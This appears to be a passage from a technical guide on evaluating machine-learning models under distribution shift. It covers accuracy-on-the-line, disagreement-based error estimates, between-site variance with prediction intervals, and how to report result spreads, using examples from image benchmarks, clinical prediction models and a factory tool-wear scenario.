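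Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where a is the slope and b the intercept. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built by much the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
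| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built by much the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

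For CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training length and the amount of training data. Each change moved models along the same line.

They explain the pattern with a simple theory. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with noise σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). In the new setting, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. The new probit accuracy is

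(α/γ) × old probit accuracy + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ.

This theory requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shortcut breaks that condition because the model relies on the cue that changes.

The pattern also appears in newer kinds of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports it in nine large pretrained models for data in tables, the format of the maintenance data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) considers it likely enough in language models to remove the effect of ordinary accuracy before comparing results on different shifted test sets.

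Without data from the new setting, an evaluator choosing between two models should usually pick the one with the better ordinary test score. Miller and colleagues add that someone who has seen a linear relationship between ordinary and shifted scores for one shift can reasonably expect it for similar shifts.

### What a good fit leaves open

Accuracy can drop a lot under a shift even when the linear fit is close. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists slopes and intercepts for several of these shifts. For CIFAR-10.2, the slope is 0.768 and the intercept is −0.287. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has a probit score of 1.282, so its predicted score on CIFAR-10.2 is 0.768 × 1.282 − 0.287 = 0.697, or 75.7% accuracy. Its error rate rises from 10% to about 24%, although R² is 0.999. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other shifts.

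| Shifted test data | Slope | Intercept | R² | Shifted accuracy at 90% ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 75.4% |

Ten runs that all scored close to 90% on ordinary data would lie close together on CIFAR-10.2 as well, around 76%.

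Fitting a line that relates ordinary test scores to scores under changed conditions requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, likewise notes that the line predicts shifted performance only if its parameters are known. An evaluator who has labelled data from the new setting can score the model on it directly, so the line becomes useful later, for predicting how the next model will do under the same shift.

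The correlation also concerns models of very different quality, whereas repeated runs of one model have almost the same ordinary test score. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained in the standard way falls within one percentage point of the curve. Two runs with identical ordinary scores could then still differ by two points under the shift, while the real differences between Jordan's CIFAR-10 seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on ordinary data. A nearly perfect line across 1,000 models is therefore consistent with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found between runs of one model.

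Some shifts produce no clear line, and it is hard to guess which. On CIFAR-10, artificial fog gave an R² of 0.990, but random pixel noise gave 0.44. The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images in which the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The range stayed wide even when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

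### When a better score goes with worse performance

A model could even get worse in the new setting as its ordinary score improves, if it relies more and more on a shortcut. Earlier studies had almost never observed such a trade-off, but Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found one in the Camelyon17 dataset, as they report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution).

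One study started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. It retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy at a new hospital fell as accuracy on the ordinary test rose. The number of passes produced this trend, while the last layer's seed made little difference. Someone who only repeated the retraining with new seeds would have seen consistent scores, even as further training made the classifier worse at the new hospital.

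The 1,000 classifiers covered only a narrow range of ordinary accuracy, so Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. In several networks, these classifiers' accuracy at the new hospital improved along with ordinary accuracy up to a point, then declined.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the decline because of how they chose their models. Most compared different network designs, which often learn similar cues, and trained each for a fixed time. Some also discarded any model whose ordinary score was below the best, which removed the models that would reveal a trade-off. Pooling networks also hides the decline, because some networks do better than others at the new hospital at any stage of training. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks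 together, the decline disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar ordinary scores but very different scores at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy in four of five further datasets. In one, a model sorts scientific abstracts from a later period by subject. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial. Its designers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test images, so a trade-off there is much less surprising. The researchers say it is difficult to estimate how common the pattern is. They expect ordinary and shifted accuracy to rise together under mild shifts and to stop doing so as shifts become more severe, but describe this ordering as informal.

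### Where the dispute stands

Later research has mostly examined why the line appears on some datasets and not on others. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) points to wrong labels in the training data. On coloured images of handwritten digits, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The same reversal occurred on a modified set of satellite images, unless training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. This could matter for models trained on maintenance logs or hospital billing codes, which often contain errors.

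Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks make ordinary test scores look too informative, because they leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test for. A linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that shortcuts are harmless in deployment.

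In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined subsets of shifted test sets. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account from MIT's computer science department, they trained thousands of models and searched for examples that the models with the best ordinary scores tended to get wrong. In some test sets, more than half of the examples were of this kind. On these subsets, models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test tended to have lower accuracy.

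Average accuracy on the new cases can rise even when accuracy falls on some of them. Suppose a model with a better ordinary test score raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on three fifths of the new cases but lowers it from 70% to 64% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 73.6%, although the model is worse on two fifths of the cases.

Anyone who searches a large test set for examples that break a trend will probably find some by chance. Subsets found this way are therefore most convincing when they correspond to something recognisable, such as one group of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues describe theirs as semantically coherent.

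The critics accept that the line appears on many benchmarks, but they dispute how well those benchmarks represent deployment. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which pattern a new hospital or factory will follow. Ordinary accuracy is a sensible way to choose between models when no other evidence is available, but it predicts poorly how accurate the chosen model will be in use.

### Estimating error from disagreement between runs

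Repeated training runs can provide evidence about deployment if the evaluator has inputs from the new setting, even without labels. The evaluator gives the same new inputs to the models from several runs and counts how often their predictions differ. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to get. For example, a factory can record sensor readings on a new production line from the first day, though it may take months to learn which machines fail.

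Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found in tests on ordinary data that the share of inputs on which two networks disagree can be surprisingly close to the share each gets wrong. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way to train a neural network.) If each network gets a share ε of inputs wrong, the share on which they disagree could range from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never make a mistake on the same input.

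Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When two networks differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%, so disagreement slightly underestimated error. When the two networks were trained on separate sets of images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

#### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues proved that the average disagreement between runs equals their average error when the runs are calibrated as a group. Runs are calibrated in this sense if, among all inputs that a share q of runs give a certain label, that label is correct for a share q of the inputs. For instance, 80% of the tools that 80% of runs label as worn must be worn.

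With two classes the proof is short. Take all the inputs that a share q of runs call worn. Two runs picked at random disagree if the first calls the tool worn and the second calls it sound, or the other way round, so the probability of disagreement is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, a share q of these tools are worn, and a random run wrongly calls each of them sound with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are sound, and a random run wrongly calls each of them worn with probability q. The total probability of error is therefore also 2q(1 − q). Since the two rates match for every value of q, they match overall. Jiang and colleagues also proved that it is enough for calibration to hold on average over the classes.

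#### An estimate of 8%, right and wrong

Suppose a new factory has 10,000 cutting tools, and many runs of a network label each one as worn or sound. All runs agree on 7,500 tools. On each of the other 2,500, 80% of runs give one label and 20% the other. Two random runs disagree on average on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these 2,500 tools, which is 800 tools, or 8% of the total, and this disagreement rate is the estimated error.

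This is correct if the runs are calibrated. In that case, the unanimous labels are all right, and the majority is right on 2,000 of the 2,500 disputed tools. A typical run mislabels a fifth of those 2,000 and four fifths of the other 500, which is 400 errors in each group and 800 in total.

Now suppose the factory has bought cheaper tools that wear out sooner, and 2,000 of the tools that every run labels sound are worn. The runs give the same labels as before, so the disagreement is still 8%. But each run now makes 2,000 more errors, and the true error rate is 28%. The runs are no longer calibrated, because their unanimous labels are right only 73% of the time.

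More unlabelled data would not correct the estimate. With 10,000 tools, the 8% estimate has a sampling error of only about 0.3 points, so an evaluator could report a precise figure that is 20 points too low.

The two-cue factory example from the previous section shows which failures disagreement can detect. At the new site, predictions based on tool strain were correct 97% of the time, and those based on time of day only 50%.

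| What the runs learned | Disagreement at the new factory | Average error at the new factory |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the strain | 0% | 3% |
| All follow the time of day | 0% | 50% |
| Half follow each cue | 25% | 26.5% |

In the last row, two runs picked at random follow different cues half the time, and when they do, they disagree on half the machines, so the average disagreement is 25%. Disagreement is a good indicator of that failure because the runs have learned different things, but it does not reveal the failure in the middle row, which the runs share.

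Even without calibration, the average error of two runs must be at least half the rate at which they disagree, because whenever they give different labels, at least one is wrong. If two runs disagree on 8% of examples, their average error is at least 4%, but it could be much higher.

#### Does calibration survive a change of setting?

Jiang and colleagues tested the method under shift with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on each kind of picture and tested them on the other three, which gives twelve combinations. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

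Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because the theorem requires calibration on the new data, which nobody can check without labels from that data. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement grew, and was worse again on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost in proportion to disagreement, so the relationship is real, but calibration does not fully explain it. Jiang and colleagues accept that checking calibration would require labels and added this caveat to their paper.

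A few labels can still be informative if the evaluator chooses them well. Disagreement between runs already identifies the doubtful cases, so the evaluator should also label a random sample of the cases where all runs agree. In the factory with cheaper tools, 27% of the unanimous labels are wrong, so inspecting ten of those tools at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. If 100 such labels were all correct, the error rate among unanimous cases would probably be below 3%.

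#### Using disagreement to find the line

Baek and colleagues combined disagreement with Miller and colleagues' line. For each pair of networks, they measured agreement, the share of inputs that both networks label alike, on ordinary and on shifted data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Since measuring agreement needs no labels, an evaluator can estimate the line like this:

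1. Collect several networks of differing accuracy.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on ordinary test data and on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
3. Convert the figures to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Check the fit. Baek and colleagues counted an R² of at least 0.95 as strong and one of 0.75 or less as weak.
5. If the fit is good, put a network's ordinary accuracy into the line to estimate its accuracy in the new setting.

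Ten runs of one network would be of little use here because they all have about the same accuracy. Saving a network at different stages of training gives a wider range of accuracies. With versions saved from a single run, a refined form of the method predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within 2.2 points on average.

The next table compares the average errors of this refined method and of plain disagreement, in percentage points of accuracy.

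| Shifted test data | Fitted line | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

In the two hardest cases, the poor fit of the agreement line is a sign that its predictions can be unreliable. R² for agreement was only 0.42 on the wildlife cameras and 0.23 on Camelyon17. But the predictions can also be wrong when the line fits well. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.996, yet for a network with 90% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% where the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

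The method also works only for neural networks. With random forests and other older methods, agreement often follows a line, but not the same line as accuracy, so the method would not suit the random forest that did best in the maintenance study. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which the two lines match for a simplified type of network, but there is no general theory.

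No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect pure concept drift. If the cheaper tools give the same sensor readings as the old ones but fail earlier, the networks receive the same inputs and agree as often as before. The fitted line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which predicts no loss of accuracy. The factory can discover the loss only by inspecting some of the tools.

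## Measuring how much results vary between sites, machines or periods

An evaluator with labelled data from several sites can directly measure how much a model's score varies between sites. This variation can be many times larger than the spread between seeds. The same methods work for machines, periods or groups of users, so "site" in this section can mean any condition of use.

### A score as a sum of effects

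Suppose the evaluator runs a leave-one-site-out evaluation with several seeds for each held-out site. A simple model for the score of run j at site i is

y_ij = μ + c_i + s_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all sites of this kind. The site effect c_i is how much higher or lower the model tends to score at site i, and its standard deviation across sites is τ. The seed effect s_ij has standard deviation σ_s, and the residual noise e_ij has standard deviation σ_e. With K sites and m seeds at each, the variance of the overall average is

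τ²/K + (σ_s² + σ_e²)/(K × m)

Running more seeds reduces only the second term, because the first depends on the number of sites. Even an evaluator who knew μ exactly would not know what the model would score at a new site, because no existing run has measured that site's effect.

### Predicting the score at a sixth site

Suppose there are five sites, with ten seeds run at each. The average scores at the sites are 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.70, and the ten runs at each site have a standard deviation of 0.004. The mean of the five averages is 0.824, and their standard deviation is 0.083, about twenty times the standard deviation between seeds. The standard error of the mean is 0.083/√5, or about 0.037. It would be almost the same with one seed per site or a thousand.

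Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, distinguish a confidence interval, which shows how precisely researchers know an average, from a prediction interval, which gives the range of true results they expect in comparable settings. The 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For five sites t is 2.776, so the interval is 0.824 ± 2.776 × √(0.083² + 0.037²), or 0.824 ± 0.25. It runs from 0.57 to 1.07, which means up to the ceiling of 1. (Older practice uses K − 2 degrees of freedom, which lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.54.)

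| Calculation | What the interval is meant to contain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs treated as independent | The average over all such sites | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Five site averages | The average over all such sites | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Prediction interval from five site averages | The score at one new site | 0.57 to 1 |

Only one of the five sites scored inside the first interval. Using 200 seeds per site instead of ten would narrow that interval to between 0.819 and 0.829 without providing any more information about other sites. Runs at the same site are so similar that the 50 runs provide about as much information about the average as five independent runs would.

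An upper limit above 1 suggests that the normal distribution fits poorly near the maximum score. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) used simulations to examine the assumption of normality for several performance measures in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. A common remedy is the logit scale, which replaces a score p with ln(p/(1 − p)) and has no upper limit. The research protocol *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* uses it to pool the c-statistic, which is another name for AUROC when the outcome is yes or no. Calculated on the logit scale, the interval for the sixth site runs from 0.47 to 0.97. The change of scale moves the lower end by ten points, and five sites are too few to determine which scale is right. An AUROC of 0.47 would be no better than guessing.

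Siemens and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of new settings expected to fall beyond a threshold that matters. If a buyer needs a score of at least 0.75, about 23% of comparable sites would be expected to score lower, based on the t-distribution, or 22% if calculated on the logit scale. This share is more useful to the buyer than the interval, and in this example it hardly depends on the scale.

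### Pooling sites of different sizes

The standard deviation of 0.083 slightly overstates the real differences between sites, because it includes evaluation noise shared by the ten runs at each site. If the score is accuracy and each site has 500 test cases, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Subtracting its variance from the observed variance gives a between-site standard deviation (τ) of 0.081. The correction matters more when sites are small or unequal in size, and medical researchers handle it with random-effects pooling.

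They usually combine it with a leave-one-site-out evaluation, which Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call internal-external cross-validation:

1. Score the model on each held-out site, repeating every modelling step on the other sites.
2. Calculate the sampling variance v_i of each score from that site's own test cases.
3. Estimate τ², the variance between sites that remains after allowing for the sampling variances.
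4. Average the scores, giving each site the weight 1/(v_i + τ²), and calculate the two kinds of interval.
5. Train the final model on all the sites.

The weights stop a large site from dominating. With τ = 0.081, a site with 10,000 test cases gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one with 100, because testing more cases at one site does not reduce the variation between sites.

If a model includes a separate baseline risk for each site, the evaluator must also decide which baseline to use at the site left out. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* describes using the average baseline or adjusting it to the left-out site's known outcome rate. Adjusting the baseline gives a fair test only if users will make the same adjustment.

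#### What clinical studies have found

Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 people in nine regions of the United Kingdom and left out each region in turn. The c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is much better evidence of stability than a small spread across seeds, though all nine regions are in one country.

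De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, got a very different result for a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, using data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies. Internal validation gave a c-statistic of 0.77, with an interval about 0.03 wide. When they left out each study in turn and tested the model on it, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so researchers who tested it on only one study could have thought it excellent or useless, depending on the study. The pooled average was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.78, but applying the formula above to the 14 scores gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.91.

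Sampling noise probably explains little of that range. De Winkel and colleagues report an I² of 92%, meaning that 92% of the observed variance comes from real differences between studies. Siemens and colleagues point out that I² is only a proportion, so it does not measure how large those differences are.

*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covers 328 patients at four dialysis centres. After a correction for overfitting, the AUROC within the whole sample was 0.701, but at the four held-out centres it ranged from 0.462 to 0.789. Most of this variation appears to be real, although noise is a more plausible explanation here because each centre had 70 to 100 patients. Samples of that size would give a standard error of about 0.06, while the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.15.

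#### Variation depends on the score

A model's results can be stable across sites on one measure and vary widely on another. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) tested a system at eight research centres, leaving out each in turn. Its ranking of patients by how soon they would deteriorate scored 0.938 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.023. For its predictions of one of the quantities that describe a patient's course over time, R² averaged 0.317 and ranged from 0.034 to 0.620.

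Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, often varies more between sites than ranking does. A model can rank patients correctly at every hospital and still predict twice the true risk at one of them. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, I² was 0% for AUROC but 83% for the overall level of predicted risk, mainly because of one hospital with few patients. Evaluators should therefore measure variation between sites separately for each score that matters to users. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) measures this variation for whole calibration curves and gives prediction intervals for the curve at a new centre.

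### When the new site is not a random draw

The prediction interval assumes that the tested sites and the new one are independent random draws from the same population. In practice, the tested sites are usually the ones that had data and agreed to share it, and the next customer may be quite different. If all five sites in the worked example buy cutting tools from one supplier, τ does not include the effect of changing supplier. A sixth site with cheaper tools could then score far below 0.57, and adding more sites with the old supplier would narrow the interval without making it account for a change of supplier.

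*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports a model for diagnosing respiratory infections at seven hospitals. Its AUROC averaged 0.684 at held-out hospitals, compared with 0.770 in internal validation. But all seven hospitals are in the Chinese province of Sichuan and follow the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the paper calls the test "quasi-external validation" and limits its claims about other places.

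Sites can also depend on one another. Five hospitals run by one company, with the same equipment and record system, may provide little more information than one or two independent hospitals.

Periods come in order, so their scores can show a trend. Suppose 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.70 are scores from five successive years rather than five sites. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but performance falls every year. A straight line fitted to the scores predicts 0.67 for the sixth year and falls below the prediction interval by the eighth. An evaluator should plot periods in order and check for a trend before treating them as random draws.

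### Two studies from 2026

Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, measured variation between seeds and between datasets in the same experiment. They trained 11 types of network on a Norwegian dataset to classify images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. They then tested the networks on held-out Norwegian videos, images from a hospital in Delhi and images from two German sites.

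Their main outcome was macro F1 over the eight classes that the datasets share. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages it over the classes, so a rare lesion counts as much as healthy tissue. They trained two of the networks with three seeds each, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.006 to 0.012. But the average score of one of these networks, Swin-B, fell from 0.312 on the Norwegian videos to 0.190 on the Delhi images, a drop at least ten times as large as the standard deviation between seeds.

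Even within the Norwegian data, the choice of videos affected scores more than the seed did. Macro F1, averaged over the 11 networks, was 0.270 on one half of the videos and 0.197 on the other.

Which network did best also depended on the outside dataset. Swin-B came first on the Norwegian and German data but fifth on the Delhi data. The network that came first on the Delhi data was seventh on the Norwegian data and ninth on the German data. A developer who tested on only one outside dataset could have misjudged which network would do best on the other.

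Hanson and Jha acknowledge that differences in labelling may explain part of such changes. The mix of classes also differs between the datasets, and macro F1 depends on that mix. The drop of 0.122 therefore combines the effects of all the differences between the datasets, and the study does not show how much of it comes from the camera or the patients. Three seeds for two networks are too few to reveal rare training failures.

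Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, divides the variance in detection delay, rather than accuracy, among several sources. Leong built a monitor for safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts sent to a language model. The monitor watches a classifier's scores and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The delay is the number of prompts that arrive between the change and the alarm. The experiment combined four classifiers, five types of shift, 20 seeds and two monitor settings, for a total of 800 trials.

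| Source of variation in the delay | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 24.8% |
| Type of shift | 23.9% |
| Particular pairings of classifier and shift | 18.6% |
| Everything else, including the seed and the monitor's setting | 32.8% |

These figures do not prove that shifts matter more than seeds. The analysis has no separate term for the seed, so its effect is included in the last row, which is the largest of the four. The study also did not retrain the classifiers with different seeds, so it provides no evidence about training instability.

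The share in the third row is also sensitive to which trials are included. It comes from the 694 trials in which the monitor raised no false alarm, and it fell to 2 or 3% when Leong filled in values for the other 106. It is easier to trust the underlying pattern, which is that the two classifiers responded to the conditions in opposite ways. For DeBERTa, the alarm took 28 prompts on average when the new prompts were paraphrases and 37 when they carried text designed to fool a classifier. For Llama Guard, the figures were 70 and 28. No single "site effect" can describe both classifiers, so an evaluator who compares models needs to estimate the variation between conditions separately for each model.

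Shares of variance also depend on which conditions the researcher includes. If Leong had chosen five nearly identical shifts, the second row would have been close to zero.

### What an evaluator can claim with few sites

In practice, hardly any evaluators have enough sites for this. De Winkel and colleagues note that external validation usually relies on a single study. Having few sites limits what the evaluator can claim, but it does not reduce the variation between sites. The table shows how the prediction interval would change with the number of sites if the mean stayed at 0.824 and the standard deviation at 0.083.

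| Sites tested | Multiplier t | 95% prediction interval | Chance that a new site scores below all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | The whole scale | 33% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.41 to 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.57 to 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.63 to 1 | 9% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.65 to 1 | 5% |

The last column does not assume a normal distribution. If the new site is a random draw like the others, each of the K + 1 sites is equally likely to be the worst, so the new site has a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the worst. Adding more sites narrows the interval only to about 0.66 to 0.99, because the sites themselves differ.

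With one outside site, an evaluator can report how the model did there and whether that was much worse than in-distribution. The site gives no estimate of τ, but similar models may. The 14 scores that de Winkel and colleagues report have a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a comparable model scores 0.88 at its one outside site, a rough interval for the next is 0.88 ± 1.96 × 0.08 × √2, or 0.66 to 1. (The √2 is there because both sites differ from the average.)

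An estimate of variation between sites that is borrowed from another study should come from one model tested at many sites. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pools 34 reports and gives an average AUROC of 0.913, with a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. But the reports cover different models and definitions of sepsis, so the interval reflects those differences as well as differences between hospitals.

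If only two sites are tested, a gap between their scores larger than sampling noise shows that performance varies, but a small gap is weak evidence that performance is stable. Two sites drawn from a population with a standard deviation of 0.083 will score within 0.02 of each other about one time in seven. Someone who had tested only the first two sites in the worked example would have seen scores of 0.91 and 0.88, with no warning that another site would score 0.70. With only two sites, the evaluator should report both scores and leave out the interval.

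*Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with three centres, where accuracy was 89.0% at one and 70.5% at the other two combined. It advises reporting the observed range, because a t-interval from so few centres is unstable, and adds that results from these three prove nothing about a fourth.

Five sites are enough for a first estimate of τ, though a poor one. Five scores with a standard deviation of 0.083 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.05 to 0.24. The prediction interval allows for this uncertainty only on average, so an evaluator cannot tell whether a particular interval covers too much or too little. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated meta-analyses of five studies that differed substantially. With one method, 60% of the 95% intervals covered more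 than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20 to 60%.

The intervals are also less reliable when sites are small. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated studies of equal size and checked how often the standard interval, with K − 2 degrees of freedom, contained the true effect in a new study. When the variance between studies was ten times the sampling variance, the interval contained the true effect about 95% of the time with five studies or more. When the two variances were equal, the figure was 93% with five studies and 88% with ten. The worked example has 500 test cases per site, so its sampling variance is easily small enough for the first result to apply.

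With five sites, an evaluator can name the worst site, give a wide prediction interval and say what the sites have in common. They can also investigate why the worst site scored 0.70, which may be more useful to a sixth site than the interval. If the cause is an old type of sensor, for example, the sixth site can check whether it uses the same type.

Sometimes a model will be used only at the sites where it was tested. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* divides Norwegian patients into five groups, one for each of the country's four regional health authorities and one for private hospitals. If only these hospitals will use the model, its performance at other sites doesn't matter. Each group needs its own score and confidence interval, and the remaining uncertainty is about how well the model will perform in future years.

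## Reporting the spread and reading other people's reports

Most readers of an evaluation see only a summary such as "accuracy 90.0% ± 0.5" and have to guess what the 0.5 measures. It can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and each of these can be calculated across seeds, folds or test cases.

### One set of runs, five versions of "±"

Suppose an evaluator divides 1,000 rows into five folds and trains with five seeds for each fold, which makes 25 runs. The average accuracies on the five folds are 88, 91, 90, 93 and 88%, and runs on the same fold have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A paper could report any line of this table.

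| What follows the ± | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over seeds, same fold | Given | 90.0 ± 0.5 |
| Standard deviation over the five fold averages | Given by the averages | 90.0 ± 2.1 |
| Naive standard error over 25 runs | 1.99/√25 | 90.0 ± 0.4 |
| Corrected standard error over five folds | 2.12 × √(1/5 + 1/4) | 90.0 ± 1.4 |
| 95% confidence interval from the corrected error | 2.776 × 1.42 | 90.0 ± 4.0 |

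The widest figure is ten times the narrowest. The naive standard error is too small because it treats overlapping runs as independent. The others are legitimate if the evaluator labels them. None of them gives the range to expect at a new factory. Estimating that range requires a prediction interval and data from several sites.

The standard deviation over folds is also no evidence that some of the trained models are better than others. At 90% accuracy, evaluation noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.1 points between folds of 200 rows (√(0.9 × 0.1/200)).

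When the runs are independent, as with different seeds on one split, a reader who knows the number of runs can convert between the standard deviation and the standard error.

| Runs | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 × standard deviation | 2.48 × standard deviation |
| 5 | 0.45 × standard deviation | 1.24 × standard deviation |
| 10 | 0.32 × standard deviation | 0.72 × standard deviation |
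| 30 | 0.18 × standard deviation | 0.37 × standard deviation |

With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is much wider than the standard deviation. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, repeats the training with three seeds. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the final model scored 63.86 ± 6.88 on coding questions, where ± is the standard deviation. For the same three runs, the standard error would be ± 4.0 and the 95% confidence interval ± 17.1.

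### What a report needs

The next table lists the items that let a reader interpret a spread. The entries describe an imaginary study of worn cutting tools.

| Item | Example entry | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Seed and split, both new in each run | Shows which sources of variation the spread includes |
| What stayed fixed | Data from three factories, January to June; model settings | Shows which differences no run could reveal |
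| Number of runs | 12 started, 10 finished | Allows conversion between figures; reveals failed training |
| Unit of splitting | Cutting tool | Shows whether the test tools were new to the model |
| Class shares | About 3% failures in every test set (60 of 2,000 rows) | Allows precision to be recalculated for another factory |
| Every run's score | A list, with predictions in a separate file | Exposes outliers and mistakes in arithmetic |
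| Results for each condition | Factory A 94%, B 92%, C 81% | Shows where the model is weak |
| Meaning of ± | Standard deviation over the ten finished runs | Prevents confusion with a standard error |

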